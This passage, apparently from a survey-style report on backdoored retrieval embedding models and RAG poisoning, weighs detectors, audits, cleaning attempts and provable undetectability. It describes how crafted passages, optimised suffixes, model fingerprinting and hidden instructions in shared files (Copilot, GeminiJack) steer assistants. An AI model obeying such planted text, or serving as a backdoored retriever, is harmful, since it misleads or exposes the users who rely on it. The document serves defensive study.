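| Change in top three results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Activation clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| Trigger inversion (PICCOLO) | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| STRIP | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| RAP | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Five of the detectors separate the two groups well for the first backdoor, but STRIP and RAP do poorly. The two trigger-inversion entries are separate runs of the same method, with the same search and scoring. STRIP and RAP treat any departure from the median as suspicious, so they may also give high scores to ordinary queries whose results are unusually unstable.

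After the attacker post-processed the model to hide the backdoor, the attack still worked and most detectors became weaker. The score for spectral signatures, one of these detectors, fell from 46.5 to 29.3 points on the first backdoor.

Even the results from before that step overstate what a defender could do. They average each run's distance from 50%, so an AUROC below chance counts the same as one equally far above it. A defender without labels wouldn't know which runs had AUROCs below chance and needed their scores reversed. For the backdoor that repeats one document, activation clustering was 35.3 points from chance on average, but its average AUROC was only 68.1%, so the triggered queries must have received the lower suspicion scores in some runs. If every run was equally far from chance, this happened in about a quarter of the activation-clustering runs and about a tenth of the spectral-signature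 runs.

The number of triggered questions is also small, about 26 of the 872 scored. A detector that guessed would typically score four or five points from chance, so RAP's 6.3 is close to useless. Before the main test, Xu and colleagues settled some choices using a second set, from TriviaQA, which contained eight triggered questions. On that set, a guessing detector would score about nine points from chance.

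The paper also lacks a more basic control, the detectors' scores on a clean retriever. Questions that share a word tend to share a subject, so their vectors may stand apart even in a model without a backdoor. Without those scores, it is unclear how much of the separation comes from the backdoor. Xu and colleagues state that they measured separation between inputs and did not judge whether the model itself was compromised.

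The buyer's task is harder than the one in this test. The test set contained triggered queries, and the researchers knew which ones they were when they calculated AUROC. A buyer doesn't know whether a trigger exists or whether any query in the sample contains it. Every detector ranks some queries as most suspicious, even on a clean model. To judge the model, the buyer would need to know what scores clean models produce on the same queries.

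### Following a query through the layers

Briglia and colleagues built a detector for their own attack, in which added code shifts the model's internal state at one layer. In an untampered model, neighbouring layers tend to hold similar states, so a sudden shift may stand out. The detector calculates the cosine between the states before and after each layer, then passes the resulting list of numbers to an isolation forest trained only on clean inputs. This algorithm scores each list by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.

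On BLIP, a model that retrieves images for text queries, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. For Qwen3-VL, the word that contributed most to the alarm was the trigger in 499 cases, and deleting it ended the alarm in 491.

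That last step makes the detector more useful than its false-alarm rate suggests. Most alarms would be false if triggers were rare, as in the earlier examples. With one triggered query in a thousand, 100,000 queries to BLIP would produce about 92 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. But the false alarms should involve many different words, while the correct ones would all involve the same word, so an operator could look for the trigger by counting how often each word is flagged. Briglia and colleagues did not test this on a mixed stream of queries. The detector may also work less well on altered weights, which need not produce a sudden shift at one layer.

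### Odd results and extra safeguards

An operator can also look for signs of a backdoor in the results, without inspecting the model's internals. Counting how often each document appears may expose the backdoor that repeats one document, but long searches are a weaker signal. In the strongest version of Xu and colleagues' attack that prolongs searches, triggered searches on HotpotQA ended with an average of 2,683 tokens in the agent's context. With the same altered retriever, 5% of untriggered searches ended with more than 2,568 tokens, so an alarm set at that threshold would probably miss about half of the triggered searches. With the mildest version, the triggered average was 1,635 tokens, well within the normal range.

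Averages over many queries would be more informative than single searches. An operator could compare the average length of searches whose questions contain a given word with the overall average, and repeat this for every common word. Xu and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

Dai and colleagues tested several safeguards against DisarmRAG, their attack on chosen questions, which makes the retriever return an instruction that weakens the language model's checking. None of them stopped it:

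- **Paraphrasing.** GPT-4o mini reworded each question five times. The altered retriever still returned the instruction in at least 99% of cases, and the attack succeeded for 81–85% of questions, compared with 84–94% without paraphrasing.
- **Combining retrievers.** The system added the scores of BM25, the keyword formula, to those of the altered retriever. The attack succeeded for 90% of questions.
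- **Filtering odd text.** A filter based on three measures of fluency and word choice left the success rate at 89%.

The result for combined retrievers depends on the weights, which were 0.3 for BM25 and 0.7 for the altered retriever. For example, if both scores run from 0 to 1, the instruction might score 1 with the altered retriever and 0 with BM25, since it shares no words with the question. A good genuine passage might score 0.8 with the altered retriever and 0.3 with BM25. With these weights, the instruction would rank higher, with a total of 0.70 against 0.65.

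| Weight of BM25 | Instruction | Genuine passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When the two retrievers have equal weights, the genuine passage ranks higher. The instruction could still reach the top five, so equal weights might not be enough. A second retriever can protect the system only if it has enough weight to override the first. Dai and colleagues tested one set of weights and did not pair the altered model with a second, trusted embedding model.

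TrustRAG, a RAG design that groups the retrieved passages and discards suspicious ones before they reach the language model, did better at first, reducing the attack's average success rate to 21.8%. The rate rose to 71.7% after Dai and colleagues rewrote the instruction with this defence in mind. TrustRAG therefore makes the attack harder, but the first figure understates the risk from an attacker who knows which defence is in use.

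A reranker from a trusted source might also push an irrelevant instruction down the list. Dai and colleagues did not test this end to end, but they showed that someone could tamper with a reranker too. Edits for 50 questions raised its score for the instruction from 0.000 to 0.999 on average and changed its other scores by less than 0.005.

### How many queries an audit needs

An obvious way to check a model is to run many queries and inspect the results. If a share $p$ of queries contains the trigger, the chance that a random sample of $n$ queries includes at least one is

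$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The trigger word in Xu and colleagues' experiments occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of MuSiQue questions. The other two rows in the table show rarer triggers.

| Share of queries with the trigger | Chance of meeting it in 500 queries | Chance in 10,000 queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99 |
| 0.8% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 373 |
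| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 1% | About 3 million |

The last column is roughly three divided by the share. An audit of a few hundred queries will therefore almost certainly include a common word, but even 10,000 queries will almost certainly miss one chosen to be rare.

An auditor can sample triggered queries and still miss the backdoor. If 0.8% of queries contain the trigger, a sample of 500 includes four of them on average. A 30-point drop in F1 on those four lowers the average over the whole sample by 0.24 points, which is too small to notice. The auditor therefore has to examine queries one by one, or group them by the words they contain.

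An audit can miss a compromised model if the test corpus lacks the kind of passage the attack promotes, and several attacks promote passages that the attacker plants later. For example, if an auditor tests the retriever of Long and colleagues on a corpus of clean prose, a query with grammatical errors will return mostly normal results, because there are no ungrammatical passages to promote. The auditor would have to add test passages with various oddities or examine the vectors directly.

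Auditors can do better than random sampling if they guess what a trigger looks like. They could test every single-token trigger by inserting each of 30,000 vocabulary tokens into ten questions, which takes 300,000 queries and is feasible for a small model. Testing every ordered pair of tokens the same way would take nine billion queries, and triggers defined by a topic or style cannot be enumerated as tokens. DisarmRAG needs no trigger, so an auditor would have to ask about one of the attacked questions to find it.

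### Searching for a trigger in an encoder

Optimisation can replace some of this guesswork. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues used a method called DECREE to apply trigger inversion to encoders. Earlier inversion methods for classifiers looked for a small pattern that pushes every input into one class. An encoder has no classes, so DECREE looks for a small image patch that gives many unrelated images nearly the same vector. In a clean encoder this takes a large patch, because the patch must cover most of what distinguishes the images. If a small patch is enough, the encoder probably has a backdoor.

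This method assesses the model without any triggered examples, which is what a buyer needs. The researchers reported high accuracy on image encoders, including versions of CLIP. The method is harder to apply to text retrievers because an optimiser can adjust a patch of pixels smoothly, but a text trigger has to consist of real tokens. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for a vector in place of a token, but that vector may not correspond to any word.

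The second difficulty is that DECREE relies on the trigger collapsing different inputs onto one point. A backdoor that always returns the same document should come close to doing this, because all triggered queries must end up near one passage. A backdoor that withholds evidence can send each query to a different irrelevant passage, so the query vectors need not collapse. DisarmRAG mostly leaves the query vectors in place and moves the instruction's vector. Dai and colleagues argue that reconstructing a trigger would be nearly impossible for their attack because it affects only a few questions, but they did not test this.

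### Comparison with a trusted model

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of an operator's download matches the one the original developer published, nobody has altered the file since publication. The check should also cover the tokenizer, the settings and any code that comes with the weights.

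A matching hash doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor, as Xu and colleagues assume. Comparing hashes also doesn't help with a model fine-tuned by a third party, because its hash will differ from the original's. An operator can test the fine-tuned model and the original on the same benchmarks, which exposes some crude backdoors. Dai and colleagues built a retriever with the TrojanRAG method and compared it with the original Contriever. The table gives recall within the top 100 for ordinary queries.

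| Question set | Original | With TrojanRAG's backdoor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 77.3% | 79.6% | +2.3 points |
| HotpotQA | 70.6% | 63.2% | −7.5 points |
| MS MARCO | 67.1% | 60.1% | −7.0 points |

The attacker had trained the model on Natural Questions, and a buyer who tested it only on that dataset would have seen an improvement. Performance clearly fell on the other two datasets, but legitimate fine-tuning on one kind of question could equally have caused this.

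#### Comparing the weights

Dai and colleagues also looked for traces of their edit in the weights. Earlier research had found that backdoors in language models can change the singular values of the weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, and a low-rank edit might add one or two unusually large ones.

The test did not detect the edit. In the edited layers, the four largest singular values accounted for 9% of the sum of squared singular values and the 32 largest for 20%, the same as in the original Contriever and in Contriever-MS. The test assumed a defender who knows which layers the attacker edited, which should have made detection easier.

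However, the test may be too insensitive for its negative result to mean much. It also found no difference between Contriever and Contriever-MS, although training on MS MARCO greatly changed that model's behaviour. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs but not which inputs it stretches, so two very different matrices can have identical singular values.

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones. After a low-rank edit, the difference is zero in every untouched layer and has only a few non-zero singular values in the edited ones. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model changes nearly every layer in a far less regular way. Subtraction would therefore expose DisarmRAG's edit if the rest of the file were unchanged. An attacker could hide the edit by also fine-tuning the whole model. Honest developers who use LoRA produce low-rank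 differences too, so the pattern justifies further checks but doesn't prove an attack.

#### Mystery shopping

If the supplier trains a new model, no original exists for comparison. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) consider a consumer protection authority that tests a training service by ordering a model from it. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe. It can't demand an identical copy of a model it has trained itself, because parallel computing and rounding make training runs differ slightly. A dishonest provider could hide a backdoor within that variation.

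The authority trains 28 reference models on trusted machines, 14 clean and 14 with backdoors it inserts itself. It measures how much the outputs of the model ordered from the provider differ from those of each clean model on a set of test inputs, and takes the median difference as the score. It uses the reference models to set the threshold above which it calls a model poisoned. The authority doesn't need to know the provider's backdoor.

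Berta and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers with semantic backdoors, which make a classifier assign a whole category of unrelated natural images to a chosen class. With ordinary training, the method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly on each of two datasets. When the authority ordered adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to be as hard as possible to classify, the method was correct for all 28 on both datasets. K-Arm, a detector that searches for a small trigger pattern, classified 19 of the ordinarily trained models correctly on one dataset and 14, the number expected from guessing, on the other.

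The method works without backdoor inputs because the backdoors had side effects. Many of the poisoned models also associated the targeted class with unrelated images that the attacker had never used. Backdoored retrievers may have similar side effects, since the document that Xu and colleagues promoted was also retrieved for some clean questions.

The perfect score is uncertain partly because the test included only 14 clean models. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five. Berta and colleagues also chose their distance measure after comparing many combinations on some of the same models. In later tests with the same measure and other network designs, the method classified all 28 models correctly for two designs and 26 for a third, which makes it less likely that the measure suited the original models only by chance.

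Applying this to embedding models would require a different measure of distance, because the axes of an embedding space have no fixed meaning, unlike a classifier's outputs, which refer to fixed classes. For example, rotating every vector in a model by 90 degrees changes (0.80, 0.60) into (−0.60, 0.80), which has a cosine of zero with the original. The rankings stay the same because queries and passages rotate together. A fair comparison would use the similarity scores between texts or the order of the results.

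Cost and access are larger obstacles. Training 28 reference versions of a large embedding model would be far more expensive than training 28 small classifiers, and someone who downloads a finished model rarely has its complete training data and procedure. The method suits a regulator, or a company that pays a supplier to train a retriever on its own documents.

### People reading the code

Comparing weights does not reveal a backdoor in a model's code, so Briglia and colleagues tested whether people could find one by reading the code. They recruited 14 machine learning practitioners, including ten PhD students and three people working in industry. Each received clean and backdoored versions of the code for Qwen3-VL and BLIP, four files in total. The added code made up about 1–1.5% of each backdoored file.

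The participants first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred for each model, without being warned about a possible backdoor. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten the backdoored BLIP file, which is consistent with random choice. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the Qwen3-VL backdoor, nobody found the BLIP one, and several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

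With one success in 14, the true detection rate for Qwen3-VL could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about a third. Five minutes is short for a security review, and a specialist auditor might do better than a PhD student. But the task was easier than a real audit in that participants knew which files to read and had a clean version of each beside the backdoored one.

A better procedure would be to compare the model's code with that clean, official version. A standard comparison tool lists every line that differs between two files, so a reviewer would have to read only the changed lines, though it would still take skill to recognise a trigger among ordinary calculations. A model with a new architecture has no official version to compare, so reviewers would have to read all of its code.

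### Attempts to remove a backdoor

An operator might try to clean a suspicious model instead of proving that it is compromised. Xu and colleagues tested three cleaning methods on retrievers based on E5, using 27,500 clean training pairs. The first method continued training on clean data for 5 to 30 passes. The second method zeroed the smallest 30% of the weights in the linear layers before the same training. In the third, called overwriting and taken from work on image classifiers, the defender plants their own backdoor and then trains the model to forget it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

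| Repair | HotpotQA: clean F1 | HotpotQA: triggered F1 | TriviaQA: clean F1 | TriviaQA: triggered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| Overwriting with many target documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| Overwriting with one target document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

None of the repairs worked. The performance gap between clean and triggered questions was still about 23 to 30 points. On HotpotQA, clean fine-tuning widened the gap slightly, from 28.4 to 30.1 points, because performance improved only on clean questions. More training did not consistently help.

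The table also favours the defender because, for each method, Xu and colleagues report the version that did best on triggered questions. An operator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't identify that version. On the other hand, even a perfect repair might not bring the gap to zero, since inserting an extra word into a question can hurt a clean system too.

In the overwriting test's check on 512 training pairs, the defender's own backdoor worked on all of them after planting and on none after unlearning, but the attacker's backdoor was still active. An operator who checked only the defender's backdoor would wrongly conclude that the cleaning had succeeded.

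Clean fine-tuning probably fails because, as with backdoors planted through training data, clean examples seldom contradict the backdoor. If the trigger word were as common in the 27,500 pairs as in TriviaQA, about 220 would contain it, compared with roughly 2,750 poisoned examples in the attacker's training. Pruning by size relies on the backdoor depending on small weights, but an attacker need not use those. Xu and colleagues did not test the more targeted method of removing units that clean data rarely activate.

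These tests cover one base model and one trigger word. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the overwriting method still needs to be better adapted to retrieval. Replacing the model with a trusted one and re-embedding the corpus is more reliable than trying to repair the compromised model.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better detectors may not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to find in practice.

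One way to build a backdoor uses digital signatures. The attacker keeps a secret key and adds a check to the model for whether part of the input forms a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before. Anyone who could find such an input without the key could also forge signatures, which cryptographers believe would take an unrealistic amount of computation. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs should therefore find no difference with any realistic number of queries.

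That proof does not cover a defender who can read the model's weights and code, as an operator who downloads an embedding model can. The signature check would be somewhere in them, although Briglia and colleagues' study suggests that people could easily overlook it. The proof applies more directly to an embedding service that an operator can only query. Although the proof is about classifiers, its argument doesn't depend on the output being a class, so it should also hold for a model that outputs a vector.

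Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for certain simple learning methods that rely on random features, where even full access to the weights does not help detect the backdoor. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and carries out the rest of the training honestly. The proof does not extend to modern embedding models, which are transformers that learn all their layers. Nobody has shown whether an undetectable backdoor of this kind is possible in such a model.

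Neither result rules out comparing the model with a trusted original. A defender who has the exact file the attacker started from can detect any change by comparing the two files' hashes.

The signature construction also limits the attacker, because only the holder of the key can produce a valid trigger and ordinary users will never type one by accident. Most of the retriever backdoors described earlier depend on triggers that occur in other people's queries, but the more often such a trigger occurs, the fewer queries an auditor needs to run before encountering it.

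## Evidence from deployed systems and model distribution

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers controlled every component of the system. A few research groups have since attacked complete retrieval software or commercial assistants. Their demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often real attacks happen.

### Crafted passages in OpenWebUI

Ben-Tov and Sharif installed the chat interface OpenWebUI locally with its default settings, including MiniLM as the embedding model. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books as the corpus and chose GPT-4o mini to write the answers.

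The attack reused ten passages crafted for MiniLM in the benchmark tests, each carrying a negative message about Harry Potter. These were inserted at random points in the first book. OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks by its own rules, and many of the crafted passages shared a chunk with ordinary text from the novel. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books present Harry.

| Text added to the book | Planted text in top three | Negative answers |
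|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 5% | 0% |
| The message with an optimised suffix | 65% | 35% |

The attack therefore still worked with a new corpus, new questions and chunking that the attacker didn't control. But 35% of 20 questions is only seven, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. Questions about how a character comes across also leave more room for a planted opinion than factual questions would.

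The attacker also needs a way to add text to the corpus, which here would mean getting the user to upload a tampered copy of the book. Ben-Tov and Sharif's other case study, the phone promotion described earlier, used a simulated search system rather than installed software.

### Identifying a hidden embedding model

Crafted passages rarely work on a model other than the one they were made for, and many services don't reveal which model they use. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) show in *The TellTail of Embeddings* that an attacker can often identify the model by querying the service.

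If the service displays the passages it retrieves, the attacker sends 20 ordinary questions and collects the results. The attacker then searches the collected passages with each candidate model to find one that returns the same top results for every question. When the service hides the order of its results, questions on a single topic work much better than a random mix. Many passages then fit each question almost equally well, so models differ more in which ones they return.

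If the service shows only a written answer, the attacker sends queries that combine a request to describe the retrieved context, an ordinary question and, at the end, a 30-token suffix. The attacker optimises the suffix on one candidate embedding model to move the query's vector towards an unrelated topic in the corpus, such as Harry Potter. An answer about Harry Potter suggests that the service uses that model.

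This works only if the suffix fails on other models. Words related to Harry Potter would pull the question towards the topic on almost any model, so the optimiser has to avoid them. With the intended model, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 with other models.

The tests covered 53 embedding models. The attacker had access to 19 of them, and the correct response for the other 34 was "unknown".

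| What the attacker sees | Questions sent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked passages, at least the top two | 20 | 100% |
| Top three passages, order hidden | 400 | 94.3% |
| Written answer only | 190 | 92.5% |
| Written answer only, full OpenWebUI installation | 190 | 83.0% |

These percentages make the method look better than it is, because an attacker who always answered "unknown" would be correct for 34 of the 53 models, or 64%. In the OpenWebUI test, the method identified 16 of the 19 candidates and wrongly named a candidate for six of the 34 unknown models, so it was right in 16 of the 22 cases where it named a candidate.

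#### The test on OpenWebUI

Garra and colleagues ran OpenWebUI locally with its default chunking and its default step in which a language model rewrites the user's question before the search. They also switched on a reranker. The corpus combined the first Harry Potter novel with computer science textbooks.

The system's rewriting of questions was the main obstacle, because it can remove the suffix. The attacker therefore sent a message before each optimised question, asking the system to pass the question on unchanged. Of the optimised questions that reached the intended model, 96% filled the top three places with text from the novel when rewriting was off, and 84% did when it was on. The reranker made little difference.

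Some of the errors may have occurred because the corpus had only two subjects, so a suffix that merely pushes a question away from computer science pushes it towards Harry Potter, even on the wrong model. Garra and colleagues did not query anyone else's service, where an operator might notice 190 conversations ending in strings of odd words.

#### What secrecy still protects

Hiding the model's name is weak protection if the model is a popular public one, because attackers who identify it can download the weights and craft passages for it. If an installation keeps OpenWebUI's defaults, they could guess which model it uses.

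Keeping the weights private is more useful. An attacker can't include a privately fine-tuned model among the candidates, and would at best learn that it resembles a public one. For example, the method mistook nomic-v1 for the closely related nomic-v1.5. Identifying a similar model may not be enough for an attack, because crafted text transfers poorly even between closely related models.

Customers can use the same method to check that a supplier runs the model it promised. It probably would not detect a backdoored copy, though, because the copy returns nearly the same results as the original for ordinary questions.

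### Copilot and Gemini Enterprise

Habler and colleagues cite attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise as "real-world incidents" of retrieval poisoning, but neither attack involved a tampered model or a passage optimised against a model's vectors.

The post *RAG Poisoning*, published in August 2024 by the security research group Zenity Labs, describes the Copilot attack. In the demonstration, an employee wants a colleague to believe that Tamir Sharbat, who wrote the post, will be the next CEO of Microsoft. She asks a language model to write a text supporting this claim, puts the question "Who is the next CEO of Microsoft" at the top and shares the file with her colleague. Copilot's search index includes the file automatically, even if he doesn't open or accept it. When he asks the question, Copilot gives the false answer, although it also cites the file, which shows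 her as the author.

Copying a question into a file is a crude way to make the file more similar to that question. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the same trick under the name "query stuffing". But Zenity Labs showed only one question, reported no ranks and did not try a file without the copied question. Copilot might have retrieved the file anyway, since few workplace documents discuss Microsoft's next CEO. Repeating the question also helps keyword search, so the result doesn't show that Copilot found the file through vector search.

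The GeminiJack attack on Gemini Enterprise relied on instructions instead of false facts. Noma Security researchers found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. The attack ran when the victim made a routine search, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, and could have leaked emails, calendars and documents.

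Press accounts place the fault after retrieval. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, attributes it to how Gemini handled the content it took in during searches. This suggests that the search fetched a document normally and the language model then followed instructions in it. Ticong also writes that the flaw affected millions of users, but this seems to mean people exposed to it, not known victims. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says only that attackers could have exploited the flaw.

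The two cases are better evidence about who can add text to a corpus than about vector ranking. A colleague could add to Copilot's index by sharing a file, even though a company might regard its internal files as a closed collection, and a sender could add to Gemini's index with an email or invitation. Operators who rely on a closed corpus to keep out crafted passages should check whether theirs is closed.

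### How embedding models spread

A compromised model reaches its victims when they download it, and embedding models are among the most downloaded. Text encoders, which include most embedding models, account for over 45% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public model repository, according to an analysis cited by Dai and colleagues. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that MiniLM-L6, the small model with 300 million downloads mentioned earlier, appeared in more than 70,000 GitHub projects by February 2025.

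An attacker would find it hard to replace such a well-known file, but many operators use adapted versions made by people they have never heard of. Dai and colleagues count more than 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3 and 67 quantised ones, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Multilingual-E5-large has at least 161 third-party variants. The table gives some of Dai and colleagues' figures for BGE-M3.

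| Variant | Purpose | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-m3-ko | Korean | 85,492 |
| bge-m3-es-legal-tmp-6 | Spanish law | 75,808 |
| bge-m3-spa-law-qa | Questions on Spanish law | 75,480 |
| bge-m3-law | English-language law | 12,800 |
| Xenova/bge-m3 | Quantised, general use | 12,330 |
| french-bge-m3 | Quantised, French | 5,229 |

Dai and colleagues use these models to show how an attacker could present a poisoned model as an adaptation for a particular language or profession. They do not claim that any of the listed models is malicious. The second name in the table looks like that of a temporary test version, yet the file had over 75,000 downloads.

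Download counts don't show how many systems use a model, because an automated build may fetch the same file many times and one download can serve a whole company. The table also doesn't give the period its counts cover. The counts do show that little-known adaptations are downloaded many times, and comparing hashes with the original developer's doesn't help in checking these files. Quantisation could also make a small malicious edit harder to see, because rounding changes weights throughout the model.

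Attackers may also be able to change a model after people have started using it. In Dai and colleagues' scenario, the attacker uploads new versions over time to target different questions. An operator whose software automatically fetches the newest version would receive each change.

Merging a suspect model with others may not remove a backdoor either. Dai and colleagues cite BadMerging, an attack whose backdoors still worked over 90% of the time after merging.

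### Malicious files and altered weights

Reports of malicious models on Hugging Face mostly concern malicious code. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, repeat a count by the security company JFrog of 400 models containing such code among more than a million, or less than 0.04%. This count does not measure how many models have altered retrieval behaviour.

Loading a model file in some formats can run malicious code. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and the computer executes them when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that give outsiders control of the machine. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this by storing only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

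A retriever with a backdoor in its weights can be a valid safetensors file, because the harmful behaviour comes from the values of the weights and the format doesn't restrict those. Dai and colleagues make this point and cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which an edit to a language model lowered its benchmark accuracy by less than 0.1%. Briglia and colleagues put their backdoor in Python code supplied alongside the weights, which the format also doesn't cover.

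A third attack, EvilModel, hides an ordinary malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights. The model only carries the program, and its performance barely changes. Verma and Patel list this attack under manipulation of weights, but unlike a retriever backdoor, it does not steer the model's output.

| Threat | What the attacker hides | Does safetensors stop it? |
|---|---|---|
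| Malicious pickle file | Commands that run on loading | Yes |
| EvilModel | A program stored in the weights | It stops the file from launching the program, but not from carrying it |
| Backdoored retriever | Altered search behaviour | No |

Verma and Patel, writing for the security company Trend Micro, recommend treating every pretrained model as untrusted, staying on a fixed version and testing for hidden triggers. Staying on a fixed version would block the later uploads in Dai and colleagues' scenario, but it would not help if the first download was already compromised. Verma and Patel also propose a standard under which publishers would supply hashes of the weights and a record of all fine-tuning. An operator could use that record to identify which original to compare an adapted model with, provided the publisher filled it in honestly.

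They point to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against machine learning systems, as a resource for planning defences. One case they take from it, dated 2023, involved tampering with models through vulnerable container registries, the online repositories from which companies download packaged software. Their summary of the case doesn't mention embedding models or altered search results.

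### Why a lack of reported cases is weak evidence

Verma and Patel's table of real-world cases contains no backdoored embedding model. Dai and colleagues cite download figures and demonstrations to support their claim that the threat is realistic, but they don't cite a compromised retriever found in use.

How much this absence of cases matters depends on how likely anyone is to discover and report one. If that chance is $d$ for each compromised model, and discoveries are independent, the probability of no reports from $m$ compromised models is

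$$(1-d)^m$$

| Compromised models in use | No reports if d = 5% | No reports if d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | About one in a million |
| 100 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

The values of $d$ are illustrative, but the real value is probably low. Scanners can search files for suspicious commands, which helps explain why counts of malicious files exist. No comparable scan exists for altered retrieval behaviour, and the detectors tested so far mostly need triggered queries or a trusted model for comparison. A user who gets an odd result will probably assume the search is just poor. An operator may also replace the model during a routine upgrade and end the attack without learning of it. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against hundreds of compromised retrievers, but very little against a handful.

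It may also mean that few attackers have tried. The Copilot demonstration needed one shared document and no access to the model, while many retriever backdoors need both planted text and an altered model. An attacker who can already plant text therefore has little reason to attack the retriever first.
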